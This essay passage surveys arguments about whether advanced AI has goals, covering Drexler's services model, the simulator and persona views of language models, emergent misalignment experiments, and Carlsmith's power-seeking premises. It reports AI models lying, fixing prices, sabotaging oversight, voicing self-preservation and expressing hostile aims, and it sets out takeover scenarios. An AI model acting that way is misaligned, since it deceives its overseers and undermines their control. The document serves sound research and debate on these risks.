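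### Superintelligence without a lasting goal

Drexler's favourite example of a superintelligent system that is not an agent is a translator, which takes in text in one language and returns it in another. Knowing chemistry helps it translate a chemistry book, and understanding human motives helps it translate a novel. The best translator might therefore know more about the world than any person does, but its task would still end when it finished translating the text.

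He supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows a very intelligent system to have a very small goal, such as translating one page quickly and cheaply. Instrumental convergence hardly applies to such a goal, because a translator with two seconds to finish a page would waste time by trying to gain control of a data centre. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips stops checking its work once the penalty for each check is large enough. Drexler expects services to have such penalties because developers optimise them for efficiency as well as quality.

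These costs have to cover the right things. If they include computing time but not water pollution, the service will save computing time and ignore the pollution, as Russell's argument about unlisted variables implies.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. This separation is routine in AI, where developers can train a system, release a fixed version and use data from many copies to improve the next release. Even a system trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, can work without receiving any reward once training is finished.

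A fixed system can't acquire new goals by learning on the job, and testers can examine the same software that customers will use. But its objective may still be harmful. The factory planner leaves nothing for the river filter even though it never learns anything. A fixed program that keeps notes could also follow one plan for months.

The remaining separation is between planning, deciding and acting. In the talk, Drexler deliberately chose a hard case, AI in war. Tactical systems have to act at machine speed, but strategy unfolds slowly enough for a commander to ask for several plans and pick one. The plans might offer different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion. Drexler expects commanders to insist on making this choice themselves, because they won't want to give up power or have a machine guess what they want.

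### Building a power plant with services

Suppose a regional government wants 500 megawatts of new generating capacity within five years. In Drexler's model, AI services could do nearly all the technical work while officials still made the main decisions.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Ask what the region needs and predict what residents would object to | How much power to buy, by when and at what cost |
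| Design | Draw up competing plans and look for faults in them | Which plan to build, or whether to ask for more |
| Construction | Order parts, schedule crews and guide cranes, each within a fixed budget | Whether to exceed a budget or change the plan |
| Operation | Run the equipment and report on the results | Whether to repair, expand or close the plant |

If no existing service can inspect a new type of weld, a development service builds one that can. Testers try it out, and it then joins the other services as a fixed product.

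Three of the five assumptions behind the catastrophe argument fail here. The services don't act as a unit, since no system runs the project and some services have opposed jobs, such as proposing a design and finding fault with it. They share no stable goal, because the government decides what the plant is for and can change its mind. Their tasks aren't open-ended, because each has a budget and a deadline. The services may still be superhumanly competent, but none has the authority or the range of skills to take over the region.

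The fifth assumption, a conflict with human interests, can still hold. Suppose the officials ask for the cheapest electricity and forget to mention the river. The winning design saves money by discharging water hot enough to kill the fish. This is Russell's problem again, but the design is still only a drawing. The officials can reject it, and the design service has no reason to stop them.

They will reject it only if somebody notices the fault. Suppose three critic services each have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If all three come from the same model and share the same blind spots, that chance could be as high as 30 per cent. Dividing the work into services is therefore much safer when the services have different blind spots.

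Construction is harder to divide safely than design. A service assigned to complete the plant in five years would have a reason to prevent anyone from cancelling the project before then, just as Russell's coffee robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it fetches the coffee. Smaller tasks reduce the problem, since a service that orders turbines has no unfinished task to protect once they arrive. But someone has to keep track of the whole project, and Drexler's arrangement is much less reassuring if a machine does that too.

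### What Drexler concedes

Drexler thinks superintelligent agents are possible. In the talk he said he would call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and is best understood as directed toward goals, which makes a self-driving car an agent. In the report he accepts that people could combine services into a unified agent. He also takes seriously the chance that one could emerge unintentionally, because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. He hopes that by then people will have superintelligent security services to contain it.

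Drexler thinks services bring ample risks of their own. They could empower bad actors, make products more addictive and help somebody build a dangerous agent. He told his audience that he worried most about instability, such as an arms race that ends in war, or somebody releasing a hacking system that wrecks the world's computers. He added that a takeover plan would have to include overthrowing the government of China, presumably at the first attempt, and that an intelligent system would advise against trying. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would be overwhelmingly competent, but a weak one if a single country or company gets far ahead of the rest.

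Drexler also says that his model is partly a recommendation. He describes how developers already build AI and advises them to continue. This advice would be unnecessary if nobody could build the dangerous kind of agent, so an advocate of AI safety could accept most of the report and still worry about developers who ignore the advice.

### Language models and the later essays

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Revisiting the report in 2023, he acknowledged that this significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be too complicated to be worth building. He now thought such agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that somebody would probably do so. He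 also worried that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could act like a dangerous one. But he still saw people adapting general models to particular jobs, so he thought generality had made specialisation easier.

By then Drexler had already reworked the services model into a proposal for "open agencies", in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. He no longer expected each service to need its own technology, but he kept the division of roles.

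Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, contrasts evolution with AI development. Evolution shaped every animal ability to serve survival and reproduction, because animals that fail to stay alive leave no descendants. Developers keep the parameters, designs and training methods that perform well on tasks, and do not select for a model's own persistence. Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. He compares AI development to breeding domestic animals for usefulness at the expense of fitness in the wild.

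The comparison is a little awkward for him, because dogs and cattle still want many things. They inherited those wants from wild ancestors, and Drexler sees a similar inheritance in language models, which learn from text by people who value their lives and pursue power. He argues that a model follows these patterns when the context activates them, whereas everything about an animal is organised around survival. A footnote lists other possible sources of self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning and economic pressure. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices developers could make differently.

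Drexler's argument about selection is a reply to people who expect AI to have a survival instinct, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot protects itself only to win games. Drexler separately points out that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that actually pursue final goals, not to those that merely reason about them, and says many discussions drop this condition. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how often training will produce systems that pursue final goals. If developers reward a model for completing long tasks despite obstacles, they may teach it to treat interruption as an obstacle too.

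Drexler's own main worry in the essay is that developers select systems for pleasing people, which could damage human judgement and independence, much as social media did by maximising engagement. Such a system would do harm by succeeding at a badly chosen objective. Russell has the same concern, but this version doesn't require a superintelligent agent.

By January 2026, Drexler had drawn the series together in a retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. In it, he admits that the title about AI not wanting anything "drops important qualifiers". He accepts that a system which persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and preserve itself, but maintains that high capability doesn't require such goals. He lists deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, among the real risks, but considers it an engineering and governance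 problem. By this point he disagrees with the advocates mostly about how likely people are to build the systems that the advocates fear.

### Whether an integrated agent would work better

When the report came out, AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo both discussed whether integrated agents would outperform assembled services. They might, because information can be lost when one service hands work to another. In the power plant example, a design service may have a good reason for putting the turbine hall beside the river, but if it passes on only a drawing, a scheduling service could move the hall to save a week and ruin the cooling. A single agent that designed and built the plant would still have the reason available.

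Shah thought Drexler's scenario was more likely than any other single scenario, because it extends existing trends, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. If one learning algorithm turned out to work for everything, he expected somebody to build an agent with it, since the agent could offer economic benefits that services had not yet captured. He also saw advantages in services, which can specialise and pool the experience of many copies.

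Drexler replies that people already divide difficult work successfully. He writes in the retrospective that nobody understands every part of a spacecraft, yet organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon. Language models have since settled part of this dispute in the critics' favour, because one general model now does work that Drexler had assigned to many separate systems. But a general model needn't have one overall goal. One copy can propose a design and another can criticise it, and neither needs a goal about what happens to the plant.

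Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, was more sympathetic. He compared services to cars, cranes and guns. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers could build a separate machine for each. He was still unsure about several points. For example, there are few past nuclear attacks to learn from, so people planning a defence against one rely on common sense from thousands of other domains. Drexler agrees that some services will need such broad knowledge but denies that this makes them agents. Language models are evidence for his view, since they acquired a great deal of general knowledge by learning to predict text.

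Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train, and whether a system that practised in simulated worlds might develop drives much as animals did, without its designers noticing. Drexler answers in the report that curiosity and practice can teach human-like skills without producing human-like life goals, though he admits that this kind of training carries unique risks.

Alexander also doubted whether agency can be separated from thinking, since thinking well includes choosing which book to read or which part of a problem to tackle first. AI coding tools now make such choices constantly when they select which files to open. Alexander was right that useful systems would need this ability, but a program can choose its next file without having any goal beyond the job.

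Finally, Alexander expected pressure to build agents, because a system that only gives people plans will achieve less than one that carries them out. Drexler thinks this pressure is weak for strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, because a system that can decide well can also offer people good options. They disagree as much about what customers will pay for as about what engineers can build. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed with him, and he reached no firm conclusion.

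### Whether the collection could become an agent

Drexler calls the case for treating a collection of services as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. A customer can also consult a service and its competitor separately, which would be impossible if they were one entity. A service that is a fixed function can't negotiate with other services or adapt its behaviour to help them. The retrospective adds that critics and monitors with opposed jobs make collusion harder.

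These points show that a collection of services need not become an agent, but they don't show that it can't. A company also divides its work among people with different and sometimes opposed jobs, yet it can pursue profit for decades and resist attempts to close it down. Drexler himself expects human organisations to use AI services to seek power and resources.

Suppose the regional government gives its power-plant services a standing order to keep expanding capacity and replaces the officials who choose between designs with an approval program. Each service still completes its task and stops, but every finished plant now triggers plans for another, so the collection pursues an open-ended goal that none of its parts has. It might not defend that goal as cleverly as a unified agent would, but people could still find it hard to stop once they depended on the electricity. The decisions that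 Drexler leaves to people are therefore as important to his model as the limits on each task. Services could also do harm together without any common goal, and human approval of each task might not prevent that.

### The agent products of 2026

Drexler thinks events have proved him right. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. Apart from his own essays, his only cited evidence for this is a February 2024 article by AI researchers at Berkeley, which is too old to be strong evidence about the agents of 2026.

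His description fits the purpose of those products fairly well. A typical coding agent is much closer to a bounded service than to a paperclip maximiser. It receives a request, searches the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and stops. It usually uses a fixed model, and may hand parts of the job to other copies. When it finishes, it has no objective to carry into the next customer's project.

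Drexler's model fits less well with how these products work. The same general model often makes the plan, chooses between alternatives and carries out the steps in one loop. Users can ask to approve each action, but they can also let the agent run for hours, in which case nobody makes the choices that officials make in the power-plant example. Memory that lasts between sessions and instructions that stay in force for months weaken the limits further. The products of 2026 therefore support Drexler's claim that very capable systems can work on limited tasks, but give less support to his expectation that people will keep the steps of planning, deciding and acting separate.

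## Language models as simulators of characters

Drexler doubts that AI systems will have a lasting goal, and his reason is the jobs people will give them. Other writers reached a similar conclusion about language models based on how developers train them. They describe a language model as a simulator that produces text by predicting how a document would continue. In their view, the goals in that text belong to its characters, and the model has no goal of its own.

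### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers run it over an enormous collection of existing documents. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that actually follows and adjusts the model so that this token would have had a higher probability. The quantity it reduces is the log loss, added up over all positions n in the text:

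L = −Σₙ ln P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the real next one. A position adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the real token a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1.

Unlike expected utility, the log loss does not depend on what happens in the world after the model makes a prediction. The documents already exist, so the model's predictions cannot change the text that comes next. A tendency to make future text more predictable, or to acquire more computers, could not lower the loss, so pretraining does not encourage it.

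The model generates text only when a program runs it in a loop. The program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining does not score the generated text.

### The model as a physics engine

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a researcher who writes as janus argued that people were wrong to treat a language model itself as an agent. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but her wrong answers are evidence about her knowledge, not about physics. In the same way, janus argued, the model governs how a text develops, but the knowledge, beliefs and aims in the text belong to the character speaking. Janus called the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra.

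One model can continue three quite different texts:

| The text so far | A likely continuation | What the character is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| A chess game between beginners, with White threatening mate | A natural-looking move that overlooks the threat | Win |
| A novel in which a detective asks a thief about the necklace in his pocket | "I've never seen it" | Mislead the detective |
| A report on a drug trial with twelve patients | "These results suggest", not "these results prove" | Avoid claiming too much |

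Suppose the chess game opens 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5, which threatens mate on f7. If the players are grandmasters, a good model should give almost all the probability to moves that stop the mate, such as 3...g6. If they are beginners, it should give a fair share to 3...Nf6, which attacks the queen but loses at once. The model may be able to find the defence, but its task is to predict the move of a beginner who is trying to win and may miss the threat.

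A model gets a low loss for predicting the thief's lie or the scientist's caution if the prediction matches the document, whether or not the statement is true. Suppose thieves in such scenes lie nine times in ten and confess the other time. A model that gives the lie a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, and one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 0.47. The best predictor therefore gives the confession a probability of 0.1, whereas a maximiser that shared the thief's goal would pick whichever move served that goal better.

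Janus used this to propose a companion to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the model's own. The same scene can contain two agents with opposite aims, and both disappear when the scene ends.

As in the misspecified-goal story, developers trained language models on an objective, log loss, that poorly captures what anybody wants from an assistant. If a model pursued this objective as the paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips, it would flood the internet with repetitive text and resist anyone who tried to stop it predicting. On the simulator view, the model has no single goal of its own and does not try to reduce its prediction error by acting on the world. The model can still be competent, and one of its characters can still have an open-ended and harmful goal.

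The argument is about what pretraining rewards, but a network can in principle learn something else, so Janus limited the claim to models that have actually learned to predict. Still, a hidden goal would not benefit a pretrained model, so anyone who suspects such a goal needs a reason to expect it.

### Role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the person then has the chatbot regenerate its answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because no object was fixed at the start. They think the chatbot's character is likewise a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on.

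They added that a hidden monologue could record one object from the start. Reasoning models now write such notes before they answer, so they can commit to an object or a plan, which the chatbots of early 2023 mostly could not do.

Role-play also explains self-preservation differently from Omohundro. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues, like Drexler, trace such talk to the human writing that models learn from, which also includes stories about computers that fight being switched off. It is unclear whether such a character would protect the servers, every running copy of the program, or only the current conversation.

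This explanation makes malice relevant again. A system that learned partly from the public's stories could imitate the computer in *2001* and be hostile in just the way that AI safety advocates had told the public not to worry about.

Shanahan and colleagues find it only somewhat reassuring that there is no agent behind the character a model plays. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a user can lose real money to a fraudster who is only a character. The effects last as long as the character does, which can be days in an agent product that keeps notes. The simulator view thus changes where people should look for a dangerous goal, but a goal held only by a character can still do damage.

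Another reply starts from Yudkowsky's point that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone listing products of two primes can multiply 53 by 59, then write 3,127 followed by its factors. A model that has read only as far as 3,127 has to factor it to predict what comes next. Predicting a grandmaster's next move may also require something like the grandmaster's search for a good one. A very good predictor would therefore contain machinery for planning.

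Janus can accept this, since a novelist can work out a murderer's plan without intending to kill anyone. But later training could also use machinery that plans for any character toward any goal.

### The assistant character

Everything so far applies best to a base model, which has had only pretraining. Developers turn it into a product through post-training, in which they train it on conversations with an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer.

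The assistant began as a character in a prompt. In 2021, researchers got a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this left the character nearly empty. The prompt showed how the assistant behaved but, unlike a novel, gave it no past or reasons for what it did. The model had to fill in the rest from other text, including what people write about AI. On this view, predictions that assistants will be dangerous could help make them dangerous.

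Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to nostalgebraist that he agreed with nearly everything except the idea that discussing future misalignment has a substantial effect. An experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, now provides some evidence against his view. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. But the experimenters deliberately increased the share of such text, so a few essays could still have little influence.

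Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that post-training selects and refines one persona from the many a model learned to simulate. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude such a goal. More likely, the model drew on the characters it had learned to simulate and completed the sentence with the best-known secret goal of a fictional AI, which comes from Bostrom's thought experiment.

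Evidence from inside the models also supports the claim that assistants inherit their psychology from pretraining. Researchers find that many of the internal patterns that represent a character's traits in pretraining text are also active when the assistant shows those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to detect in the internal activity of base models as in that of finished assistants, so post-training did not create those representations. However, representing an emotion such as anger is very different from having a goal.

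It is harder to tell whether the assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model may be like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals itself. At the other, it may be a "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. In between, the model may contain a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, for example, it might learn to try one persona after another until the user stays. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of the personas aimed at it, much as the power-plant services could pursue expansion.

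One of their tests gives some reason to doubt the pure operating-system view. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails, then had the model continue the user's sentence at the point where the coin lands. It gave heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across fifty versions that varied the tasks and the sides of the coin, the finished model favoured the outcome that led to the task the assistant prefers, while its base model was typically near fifty-fifty.

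A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, so something about the assistant's preferences had spread to text that the assistant was not writing. The cause could be an agent using the assistant as a disguise, or a general tilt toward stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer. Other behaviour makes the first explanation less plausible. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, just as a base model might. A disguised agent would presumably have some aim to pursue there too.

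### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues tested how firmly post-training fixes the assistant's character. They took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on 6,000 coding requests with insecure solutions. According to Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the requests were ordinary and the answers never acknowledged the flaws. Betley's team then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code. Another model rated each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment.

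GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, the newer GPT-4.1 about 50 per cent, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct 4.7 per cent. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed an intention to destroy humanity. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the procedure on the Qwen model and got 6.6 per cent, which is consistent with the original figure given their sample of 400.

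The control conditions matter more than the headline rates. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. If insecure code damaged the models directly, the educational version should have damaged them too. The persona account explains the difference, because someone who slips a vulnerability into a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who supplies one for a lesson is being helpful.

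In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training a model on bad advice can misalign it, just as training it on bad code does. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the features before and after training. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment entirely from the model trained on insecure code.

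In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

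A model can evidently learn to misbehave broadly by more than one route. Drake and Eberstadt trained a general-purpose Qwen model on the same insecure code in two ways. A method that learns only a small adjustment to the model produced 3.4 per cent misaligned answers, and full retraining produced 0.3 per cent. Full retraining on openly harmful medical advice did spread the misbehaviour, and steering the model away from the villain direction during that training raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24 per cent to about 50 per cent.

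The experiments best fit the view that a model can produce many characters, and that post-training makes one of them the likely default but not a permanent one. A stable character in the strong sense should have survived training on 6,000 examples of bad code. The results fit an optimiser with one goal even less well. After that training, GPT-4o still gave acceptable or incoherent answers about four times in five, and a system planning to destroy humanity would have good reason not to tell the person asking. Omohundro and Bostrom expect an agent to protect its goals from change, but narrow training changed these models and 200 examples changed them back. The results can't exclude an optimiser that hides its goal well, but they do show that assuming a model has no single overriding goal doesn't make its behaviour predictable.

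### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

Reinforcement learning removes the premise janus relied on. The model writes something, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a program, the score depends on whether the repaired program runs, so the effects of the model's actions influence its training. Developers increasingly train models this way on long jobs because customers will pay for finished work. Shanahan and colleagues had already warned that such training might start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

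Training might do so by narrowing the range of characters the model plays. Suppose half of a model's answers to a maths problem come from a careful character who is right 80 per cent of the time, and half from a careless one who is right 20 per cent of the time. If training makes every right answer ten times as likely relative to every wrong one, the careful character's share of the answers rises to about 75 per cent, even though the reward depends only on the answers and not on which character gave them.

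This example follows the mathematical model in *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which also measured the effect. The researchers trained a model on maths problems with automatically checked answers, then told it to play various parts. Its accuracy on a harder set of problems ranged from 28.6 to 46.0 per cent depending on the part before the training, and from 34.0 to 49.6 per cent afterwards, so the part mattered slightly less. The model's score for staying in character also fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. When the training included a variety of parts, accuracy varied even less and the role-playing score rose to 3.41. A model rewarded for outcomes can evidently still play many characters if developers train it to.

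Reinforcement learning can also bring out a bad character. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned even though the training gave it only a score and no examples to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, so the training seems to have selected a character the model could already play. But in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the researchers found no broad misalignment, only more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This behavior looks more like a set of habits that help a model get a high score than like a stock villain.

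Goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random settings and reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate. They expect language models to stay closer to their personas, because reusing a planner built in pretraining is easier than learning a new one. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that personas did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. But they think it plausible that the persona account will become much less useful as training grows.

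None of these experiments trained a model mainly on tasks that last for hours, so the small tests with maths answers and bad advice are weak evidence about such a model. Janus's description still seems right for a base model. But once developers have trained a model mainly on long tasks, the claim that its training ignores effects on the world is false, and the claim that it has no goals loses its main support. The persona account may still describe the model's behaviour, but researchers would have to test the model to show this, because it no longer follows from how the model learned.

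A model's behaviour can be hard to interpret. When told to maximise profit in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It could have been portraying a ruthless trader or pursuing profit as a goal-directed planner. Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives applies in both cases.

If training does give a model one persistent character, the system becomes more like the unified agent that critics call speculative, because every copy brings the same dispositions to every conversation. But a persistent character need not have one goal for the world. Two copies of the same conscientious assistant could negotiate against each other, one seeking a low price for a buyer and the other a high price for a seller.

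## The advocates' answer: how much agency the argument needs

Many people who work on AI safety accept that a language model that plays many characters is very different from the paperclip maximiser, and so is a set of AI services that stop when their tasks are done. But they argue that a system with several changeable goals and plenty of rivals could still take power from people, so the danger never depended on a perfect optimiser. Some also describe disasters in which no AI system has a dangerous goal at all. Each of these arguments requires fewer of the five assumptions, but it may also support a milder conclusion.

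### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most careful version of the reply. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to avoid relying on utility functions and instead considers systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that its model is good enough for it to work out what it could do with more computing power, or what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness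 because its model covers only the board.

Carlsmith argues from these properties to catastrophe in six premises about the period up to 2070. His probability estimates are from 2021, and each is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Bearing on the five assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Drops unity, a constant goal and open-ended planning, and asks for less than superintelligence |
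| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | None |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to release, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | Conflict with people need arise only in some situations |
| Some released systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Drops unity again, since many systems can share in the damage |
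| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | Needs overwhelming competence, but many systems can supply it together |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, because it is a judgement about value |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction and a permanent loss of control would both count. His six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

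### What Carlsmith leaves out

Carlsmith says he does not assume that an agent maximises expected utility, plans in every situation, or has objectives that are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. A system that plans only when given a task still counts as an agentic planner. So does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. By this standard, a language model that plans as a buyer in one conversation and as a seller in the next could be an agentic planner in both.

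The planner can also consist of parts that do not plan, much as the power-plant services could pursue expansion together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with separate systems that propose strategies, predict their effect on earnings, predict whether judges would find them legal and ethical, and divide the chosen strategy into tasks. He offers this in answer to Drexler's services model, but it shows only that somebody could assemble an agent from services, not that most collections of services would become one.

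Carlsmith also drops the idea that a single machine must take over. He points out that no one person or government rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Many AI systems could compete with each other and still leave people in the chimpanzees' position.

Carlsmith is stricter about the kind of conflict that matters. Suppose an AI system that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objective makes it supply only one during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but if the system does nothing to keep control of the grid, engineers can shut it down and correct the objective. He thinks an existential catastrophe would come from systems that try to gain or keep power, because people would find those much harder to correct.

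Instrumental convergence links a flawed objective to power, and Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim about what to expect by default. One of his examples is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock up a ramp before the seekers could reach it. The agents did this without any goal that extended beyond a short game. The researchers seem to have designed the arena to see whether the agents would learn to use tools, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge but not how often it would.

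Carlsmith also considers the objection that plenty of intelligent people don't seek power. He quotes Pinker's joke that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer, namely women. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The reply is fair, but it makes the prediction depend on how easily an AI system could gain power, and so on the world around the system as much as on its goals.

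### How long a goal has to last

When Carlsmith explains how a system would take power, he brings back some of what he leaves out of his definition. His February 2025 essay lists the conditions for taking power more fully. One is "execution coherence", meaning the system must carry out its chosen plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities. Another is a long enough time horizon. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it would run out of time before it could use them.

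Long plans can demand a lot of execution coherence. If a system has a 1 per cent chance at each step of dropping its plan for something else, it will complete a 100-step plan about 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about four times in 100,000. A system that kept notes might return to the plan after a lapse, so its chances could be much better. Even so, a system needs a steadier goal to overthrow a government than to steal a password, because the plan is much longer.

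Carlsmith also worries that a system might behave well in tests so that its developers will release it. Like the factory planner that expects inspections, such a system needs an objective that outlasts the test. His argument therefore requires a goal that lasts as long as the plan, but not one that stays the same in all circumstances.

The 2025 essay also explains why an incentive to gain power is not enough. A system has to prefer its best way of seizing power to its best way of behaving well. Suppose a system that buys a company's supplies values doing the job properly at 60. It values gaining control of the company's money at 100 and getting caught at 0, and its dislike of fraud takes 10 off the value of trying. If the probability of success is p, trying is worth 100p − 10, so the system tries only if p is greater than 0.7. The company can prevent the theft by making the system dislike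 fraud more, by making its ordinary work more satisfying or by improving the accounts department.

These safeguards stop working if the system is certain to succeed and can choose a method that it doesn't mind. The comparison is then 100 for control against 60 for continuing to buy supplies. Even if control were worth only 61, the system would take it. With a 90 per cent chance of success, however, the attempt would be worth about 55, and the system would keep buying supplies. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic literature assumed this extreme case by imagining a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. He finds such a lead disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very fast, but far from certain, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help to guard against the new one.

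He is less optimistic about a world that relies on powerful AI systems to restrain each other, because those systems might cooperate against people or independently stop following instructions. That argument no longer requires one dominant system, but it requires many systems to have motives their developers failed to control.

### Whether the system has to want anything

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that an AI system wants something, in the sense that matters, if it behaves as though it does, whatever goes on inside it. A chess engine has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen and counters whatever its opponent tries. Learning that the engine doesn't really want to win wouldn't help the opponent. A machine that could steer events in the world as reliably as the engine steers a game would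 be just as hard to beat.

This way of speaking relies on an idea that the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Somebody could in principle predict a chess computer's moves by calculating what its circuits will do or by studying its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules, wants to win and will choose a sensible move. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in plenty of detail, and there is nothing more to having them.

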